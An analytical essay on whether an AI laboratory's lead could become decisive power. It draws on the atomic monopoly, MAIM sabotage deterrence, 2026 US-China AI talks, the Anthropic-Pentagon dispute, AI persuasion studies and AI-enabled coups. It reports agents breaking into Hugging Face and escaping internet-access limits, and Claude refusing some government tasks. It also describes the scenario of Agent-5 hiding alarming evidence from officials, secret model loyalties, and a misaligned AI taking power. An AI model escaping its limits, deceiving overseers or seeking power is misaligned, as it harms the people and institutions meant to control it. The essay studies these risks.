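The closest precedent for a laboratory's lead is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which looked more powerful from outside than it was. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were kept unassembled, and a team of 39 needed two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry them, and the bombers needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

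In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States didn't have enough bombs for a large attack until its monopoly was nearly over. Its stockpile reached roughly 170 bombs that year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August.

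According to Pimpale, some Americans, including senior officers, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. NSC-68, a major 1950 government policy paper, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't win the war. Eisenhower later objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

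The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for a permanent system of control. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. This plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could inspect anything. The plan failed in the United Nations.

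The American atomic monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, and it let the United States shrink its army with less worry. But the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The bombers that the United States sent to Britain during the blockade couldn't carry atomic bombs. An airlift supplied the city with food and coal until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade.

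Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the deal he wants the leader to offer. But five countries had already tested bombs when the main non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty is weak evidence of what a monopoly can obtain. A leader in superintelligence might gain more from its lead than the United States did from its nuclear monopoly if its systems could quickly turn one advantage into the next. It would still have to build large arsenals and many satellites to threaten a nuclear power, and rivals could act during that time.

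### What rivals could do in the meantime

A rival's simplest response is to build more weapons. China went from about 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. Each new silo, launcher or submarine is another target the attacker has to destroy, but Pimpale warns that a leader with much cheaper production could eventually outspend a rival that relies on this response.

States may act on fears about AI before anyone has built the systems they fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, affect the risks countries will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. A government that expected to lose its deterrent in five years might adopt a launch-on-warning policy now.

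A rival could also attack the AI project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that this threat already deters bids for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival racing for sole control of superintelligence could corrupt the rival's training runs, hack the power supply or cooling of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expects this response, none gains by racing. The paper recommends agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

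Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to judge what a laboratory is about to achieve and act before the laboratory succeeds. A better algorithm is harder to detect than a data centre, which is easy to see from space. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that rivals might miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary research for one.

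A rare event produces many false alarms even when the spies are good. Suppose a laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the danger line in a given month, and a rival's spies detect a crossing 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other months. The chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Almost three in four alarms would be false, so a government that bombed a data centre after each one would start wars without cause. Spies inside the laboratory could make false alarms less common, which is one reason theft and deterrence are hard to separate.

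It is also unclear at what point rivals should act. If they wait for superintelligence, they may be too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that they would need to act earlier, when a project begins to automate its own improvement. But laboratories are automating AI research gradually, and the 26 per cent of it that Claude "leads" at Anthropic is not an obvious reason for an attack.

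The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised the problem of escalation in a 2025 commentary. A strike on data centres in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could answer with nuclear weapons. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites but didn't.

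Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or exact red lines. That is a good answer for hidden sabotage, which a state can attempt on weak evidence and later deny, but it is less convincing for bombing. Hidden sabotage, however, may only slow a project down. Pimpale thinks even the strongest measures work only if the rival acts before the leader has trained the systems that give it the advantage. If the leader is two months ahead, a rival might have only weeks to notice, decide and act.

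MAIM gives a leader reason to worry but doesn't give its rivals a reliable way to stop it. The threat of sabotage would be strongest against a project that needs years of visible construction, and weakest against one that could win with software already running in a hardened building.

### Bargaining, and the talks of 2026

A treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the compute that states use for military research. Pimpale doubts the leader would sign one, because only the side behind would gain. Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could break it by racing through an intelligence explosion. But a leader still vulnerable to sabotage or nuclear war could also gain from a deal. Its reasons to bargain are strongest before its new defences work, but that may also be when it is most confident of winning. In *AI 2027*, the American side rejects China's offer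 at this point.

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under the Trump administration's trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

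Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's own account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

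Human control may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it wouldn't prevent a disarming strike that a human leader ordered. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold one another to it.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The governments had set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

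The incident channel could help with false alarms. If Chinese officials suspected that an American laboratory was close to a decisive breakthrough, they could ask about it before deciding whether to sabotage it. But the announced terms include no inspections, so the officials would have to judge whether to believe the answer.

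## Who has authority over the laboratory

An American official asked such a question would have to find out what the laboratory was doing, and could promise to stop the work only if the government could make the company obey. The government probably could, because a laboratory depends on many things that other people control.

### What a laboratory can't supply for itself

Outsiders can exert control over a laboratory fastest through its electricity supply. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes, and a grid operator can cut it off in seconds. Some companies install their own gas turbines, but these still need fuel and permits.

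Control over chips works more slowly. A laboratory that can't buy new ones can still use those it has, so stopping deliveries would limit what it can do next year but wouldn't affect its work next week. Many laboratories also rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which could lock them out.

A laboratory needs courts to enforce its contracts, and judges can fine a company or jail executives who defy an order. The banks that hold its payroll money will freeze its accounts if a court tells them to. Its staff can resign or report what they have seen. The laboratory's guards couldn't hold off an army, and it relies on the state to protect it from foreign spies.

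Automating research would weaken the staff's power over the laboratory. If models do most of the work, the laboratory loses less when a hundred researchers walk out, and fewer people know enough to warn an official. But the laboratory would probably need even more chips and electricity.

These dependencies make it easier to stop a laboratory than to take over its work. Officials who seized a data centre would still need people who knew how to run the models, and would have to judge whether the models would follow instructions from their new owners.

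### What American law can compel

| Power | What it could compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Whatever the company agrees to | The company can refuse, and the government must then buy elsewhere |
| Procurement exclusion | Removal of the company's products from government systems and contractors' government work | The company can keep doing research and serving other customers |
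| Export rules | A licence before chips, or potentially model weights, go abroad | They do little to control what a laboratory does at home |
| Defense Production Act | Filling government orders before other customers' orders, and giving the government information | It is unclear whether the President could make a company retrain a model without its restrictions |
| Nationalisation | Handing over the whole company | It would probably need a new law, and the government would have to pay compensation |

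President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also lets a president allocate materials and facilities. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses roughly this power to get other companies' compute for OpenBrain.

If the government nationalised a laboratory unlawfully, the seizure could have most of its effect before the courts reversed it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, but by then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks, about as long as OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent.

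### China's position

Chinese officials face fewer legal obstacles, and a Chinese laboratory would struggle to refuse the armed forces and then sue them. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, the Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and no court is likely to overrule the party's leaders. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public.

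Officials with greater authority over a laboratory don't necessarily know what it has built. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Officials could still ask about an in-house model, but they would need some reason to.

### Anthropic's refusal

The main American test of who has authority over a laboratory is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. By February 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It said that this surveillance was already illegal and that its own policies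 restricted these weapons. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide how the military could use Claude, not about a particular announced operation.

On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to switch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which have Pentagon contracts and rent Anthropic much of its compute. Anthropic replied that Hegseth could restrict only the work that contractors did for the Pentagon.

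The government then made formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged them in two cases, one before Judge Rita Lin in northern California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Government's action | Whom it affected | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Judge Lin suspended it |
| Hegseth's instruction | Military contractors, in all their dealings with Anthropic | Judge Lin suspended it |
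| Designation under a 2011 defence law | Military suppliers | Judge Lin suspended it, then set it aside |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law | The Pentagon, and contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, Judge Lin's suspension took effect on 2 April, five weeks after Hegseth announced the instruction to contractors. The instruction was the measure most dangerous to Anthropic's research because it threatened the company's supply of compute.

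In August Judge Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works".

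The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), because the 2018 law defines risk more broadly. The definition includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had good grounds for the exclusion. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and a dispute about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure that it would work when they needed it.

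National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. By the same reasoning, a software supplier that could cut off a customer for not paying might also be a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the defense secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat.

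The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still upheld the designation, on the grounds that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Whether or not the ruling was right, a developer has some influence over what an army can do if the army relies on its model. That influence could survive a government takeover of the developer if restrictions on the model's use were built into its weights.

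On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion remains in force.

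### How hard Claude was to replace

The government said Claude was too risky to use but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic raised this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A Pentagon memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. At the time, the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran. The memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

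Contractors had to remove the products from their Pentagon work too. A government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* said most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had done so throughout their supply chains. A contractor might not know, for instance, whether a program it had bought contained code from Anthropic.

The 180 days ended on 2 September. Nine days later, the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). About eight months after the designation, it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). During those months the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos for its own operations.

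Eight months is four times OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. Also, the Pentagon could switch suppliers only because other companies had comparable models, and OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks on the day of the ban. If only one laboratory had a decisive capability, the government would have to accept its terms, use force or do without.

The punishment didn't stop Anthropic's research either, and the company kept its two restrictions. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.02 per cent of the more than $900 billion at which investors reportedly valued the company later in the year. However, Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars from cancelled contracts.

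The government could punish the company but could not quickly replace its model or make the company change its terms. The dispute is weak evidence of what officials would do about a dangerous model still inside the laboratory, because it was about a model the military already had, and the government never tried to seize the weights.

### Pauses, promises and a new post

Laboratories have also stopped some work voluntarily. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. After an agent got around limits on its internet access in September, OpenAI said it would pause further training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools.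 The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence that companies can stop even when rivals are close behind. But the companies chose what to stop, and OpenAI said it would resume once confident in its safeguards. A government that relied on voluntary pauses would depend on the companies' judgement in a crisis.

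Employees, whom laboratories still need, have applied some pressure of their own with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, so a company can fight one part of the government while cooperating with another.

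Gizmodo reported on 4 October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An intelligence chief is well placed to find out what laboratories are building, but he would still need a legal power or a president willing to act to stop a laboratory.

State laws are narrower than the accord, but they are enforceable. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and has protected employees who reveal certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither state can take over a laboratory, and the two laws don't give officials day-to-day control of its research.

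### Whether officials would act in time

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to be running some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks it won't leave something so important to a start-up. The Anthropic dispute gives his prediction some support. Officials tried to cut a company off from the military's suppliers over two contract terms, and would have far stronger reasons to act against a laboratory that could disarm a nuclear power. Courts might also defer to such officials. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, partly because it didn't want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

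But officials can't take control of a capability they don't know about or don't understand. The misunderstanding that Judge Lin found concerned a model the Pentagon had used for some time. A laboratory can also misjudge its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been broken into on 11–13 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and officials could hardly have known before then.

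Aschenbrenner's expectation is more plausible for routes that take years and need factories, since officials would have time to notice and the laboratory would need their permission. It is less plausible for hacking or secretly advising a few powerful people, because a laboratory could begin either with a model it had never released. Officials might also understand the danger but let the work continue because they fear China, as the President does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

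### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can observe a laboratory's buildings, power use and chip purchases fairly well, but they can learn little from these about what its newest model can do, and depend mostly on the company for that information. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal progress, but each needed the cooperation of the company involved.

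In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This could give outsiders a much earlier view of in-house models, depending on which models the evaluators can test and whom they may tell about the results.

California's law also covers internal deployment. The largest developers have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a model that no customer has seen, but the developers write the assessments themselves.

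Quarterly summaries would also be too slow for the research speeds in *AI 2027*. At OpenBrain's pace of a year's progress a week, 13 years of progress could occur between summaries. An evaluator working in the building could notice a dangerous change within days, if the company gave them its newest model and let them warn the government without asking permission.

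## Gaining political power from inside

An evaluator's warning helps only if officials are willing to act on it, and a laboratory or its AI systems might win those officials over first, by persuading the public that elects them or by becoming indispensable advisers. They could also help someone take over the state by force.

### Persuading many people

Conversations with AI change political opinions, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political opinion, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the opinion again. Opinions moved nearly 12 percentage points more among people who talked to the most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o than in a control group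 that had no such conversation.

A research lead may add less to a laboratory's power to persuade than one might expect. Ten times as much training compute made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues got a bigger gain by having a model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, from which a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on about 56,000 conversations. This method raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign with the right data might therefore persuade people almost as well as a laboratory with far more compute. But all these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and a superintelligence might find methods that the trend doesn't predict.

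*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which the 2025 experiments hadn't done. In four experiments, 6,923 participants each chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

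| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

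The AI probably won because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

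In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

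None of these experiments measured votes. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and no opponent replied to what the persuader had told them. Suppose a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to have one such conversation, and one in 100 of them switches parties for each point that opinion shifts. In a two-party race, each switch changes the margin by two votes. Conversations on the eve of the election would move the margin by 0.05 × 12.9 × 2, or about 1.3 points, while conversations many months earlier would move it by only 0.2 points. A 1.3-point change could decide a close election, but voters may be harder to move on parties than on single policies, and the other side could use AI too.

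Getting people to talk to a chatbot is therefore as important as persuading them, which gives a large advantage to a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a contest have equal access to the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will argue for. But a laboratory gives up much of its reach if it keeps its best model in-house, because it can use this advantage only with a model it has released. Outsiders can also test a public chatbot for bias by asking it the same questions from different accounts.

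### Becoming indispensable to a few

A laboratory could also gain influence by advising a few hundred officials, without persuading millions of voters. Agent-5 does this in *AI 2027*. It can't talk people into whatever it likes, and Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person. They think their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

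In AI 2027, officials want to believe Agent-5. The Oversight Committee has already decided that the system is probably safe, and officials are busy with job losses, the opposition party and China. Agent-5 makes sure that they see reassuring evidence and that alarming evidence never appears. In its advice, it plays down arguments for anything that would go against its interests. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. The scenario's summary adds that the officials who decide whether to slow down would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

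Ordinary lobbyists, however, face other lobbyists. A senator who hears from an oil company can also hear from an environmental group, and an official who distrusts one company's AI model can consult another's. But Agent-5 has no domestic competitor of similar ability. It also advises many offices at once, so it has information about what each one wants, which few human lobbyists could gather. The story would be less plausible if several companies had models of similar quality, unless those models had the same bias.

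Occasional checks would often miss bias in an adviser's recommendations. Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations are slanted, and an expert who examines a slanted one has a one-in-five chance of noticing. Checking one recommendation at random then has a 1 per cent chance of revealing bias, and 50 such checks have only a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). An independent AI model that was no better at noticing bias could make 500 checks, which would raise the chance to more than 99 per cent. A second supplier's model is therefore valuable as a check even if it gives slightly worse advice.

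Some officials already consult AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Neither case shows whether AI changed a decision. Researchers could get better evidence by giving officials deliberately wrong advice and seeing how often they follow it, or by taking the AI away and seeing how well they manage.

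The Pentagon's removal of Claude comes closest to that second test. The Pentagon could do this because other companies had comparable models. Advice gives an adviser power over its client only if the client can neither judge the advice nor get it from someone else. Otherwise it mostly strengthens the client, as the wartime scientists' advice did.

### Seizing the state

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will collect taxes. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check on rulers by replacing the soldiers and officials. A small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

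Soldiers can check a leader's power by not carrying out orders, as happened in South Korea. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and hadn't done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. Robots that obeyed only the president would have carried out the orders.

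Suppose a ruler needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 59 per cent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Davidson and his co-authors describe three risk factors. The last column of the table adds what must happen before each could lead to a coup.

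| Risk factor | How it could lead to a coup | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces people with AI systems that obey nobody else | Armed forces and ministries let AI do the work of soldiers and officials |
| AI with secret loyalties | Someone at a laboratory trains a hidden loyalty into a model, which passes security tests and acts on it later | Armed forces or ministries install that model or its descendants |
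| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few people use it for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design until they are strong enough to act | A laboratory keeps its best model from everyone else, and the few find a way to turn its work into force |

The proposed safeguards address each of these. Governments would set rules for official use of AI, so that military systems follow the law instead of one person's orders. Laboratories would have their models audited for secret loyalties, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model couldn't control all of them. Laboratories would also share their best capabilities with several groups that could monitor one another.

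Some of these safeguards are harder to apply than others. A government can write a rule into a contract, but auditors may not know how to find a loyalty that a skilled engineer has hidden in a model. Sharing a model widely also makes it easier to steal. The rules on military AI are meant to restrain the head of state, who may also be the person best placed to impose them.

### What research on coups adds

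Real officers watch one another, whereas the calculation about 20 commanders assumed that each decides alone. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and explained them as coordination games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

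If backing the loser is equally dangerous whether the coup fails or succeeds, an officer who wants only to be safe should join once he thinks it has a better than even chance. A whole army could therefore change sides if its officers' estimate of that chance rose from 45 to 55 per cent. Plotters have often seized radio stations partly because a confident broadcast can convince officers that the coup has already succeeded.

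By this reasoning, AI could help plotters long before it replaced most soldiers. A few machines certain to obey might convince the remaining officers that the coup would succeed, though the officers might still doubt it because nobody would have seen the machines fight. High rank alone doesn't ensure that others will go along with a coup. The Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB security service helped lead the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within three days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

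About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a dissertation, attributes this high rate to plotters acting only when they have some assurance of winning, since they risk prison or death. If AI gave more plotters that assurance, attempts could become much more common even if the success rate stayed the same. The dissertation counts 491 attempts since 1950, or only about four for every 100 years of a country's existence. Attempts have become less frequent, falling from about a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year since 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

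These records are a limited guide to the cases in *AI-enabled coups*. Powell and Thyne's widely used list counts only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. It excludes a president who uses loyal AI to escape the limits on his office, and a company that tries to take over from outside the state.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would also have to trust their AI systems to take power and then hand it over. Few people would be able to control the systems at that moment. This might deter a careful plotter, but a careless one could give a misaligned AI the opportunity to take power for itself.

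### Why deployment has to come first

A laboratory could use robots loyal to it in a coup only if an army had bought them. As of late 2026, no armed force has robots that could hold a capital city by themselves, so anyone attempting a coup would still need human soldiers. AI could help them plan it, hack communications or spread false reports of success.

Armed forces might take years to deploy systems that could replace soldiers. That delay weakens this route for a laboratory whose lead lasts only months, because the armed forces might be buying from a competitor by then. A secret loyalty could outlast the lead if the model that carried it helped to train its successors and passed the loyalty on, but it would matter only if the armed forces bought one of those successors.

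A head of state is in a stronger position than a laboratory because he already commands the armed forces and can order them to adopt AI faster. He doesn't need to own the best model, only one good enough to replace people who might refuse orders. The slow steps between invention and use are therefore less of an obstacle to a ruler who wants more power at home than to a laboratory that wants power over the ruler.

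### Buying influence

A company can also buy political influence with the money it earns from AI, without superhuman persuasion or robots. One per cent of OpenBrain's 2026 revenue in *AI 2027* would be $350 million. That is more than Elon Musk, the largest donor, reportedly spent on the 2024 American elections, and about 2 per cent of the roughly $16 billion spent on all federal campaigns that year.

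A company can pay for lobbyists, advertisements and jobs for former officials, promise a data centre to a politician's district, or buy a newspaper. But each extra dollar probably buys less influence, because campaigns soon reach most of the people they can reach, and opponents raise money too. AI companies and their backers already fund both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. In 2025 technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who wanted light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules.

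Bought influence may be enough to win a contract or delay a law, and a year's delay could matter a great deal to a laboratory that expected to be far ahead by then. But such influence gives much less control over a government that changes its mind. After the 2024 election, Musk led the new administration's cost-cutting effort and had unusual access to President Trump. In June 2025, days after Musk left that job, the two quarrelled in public and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.
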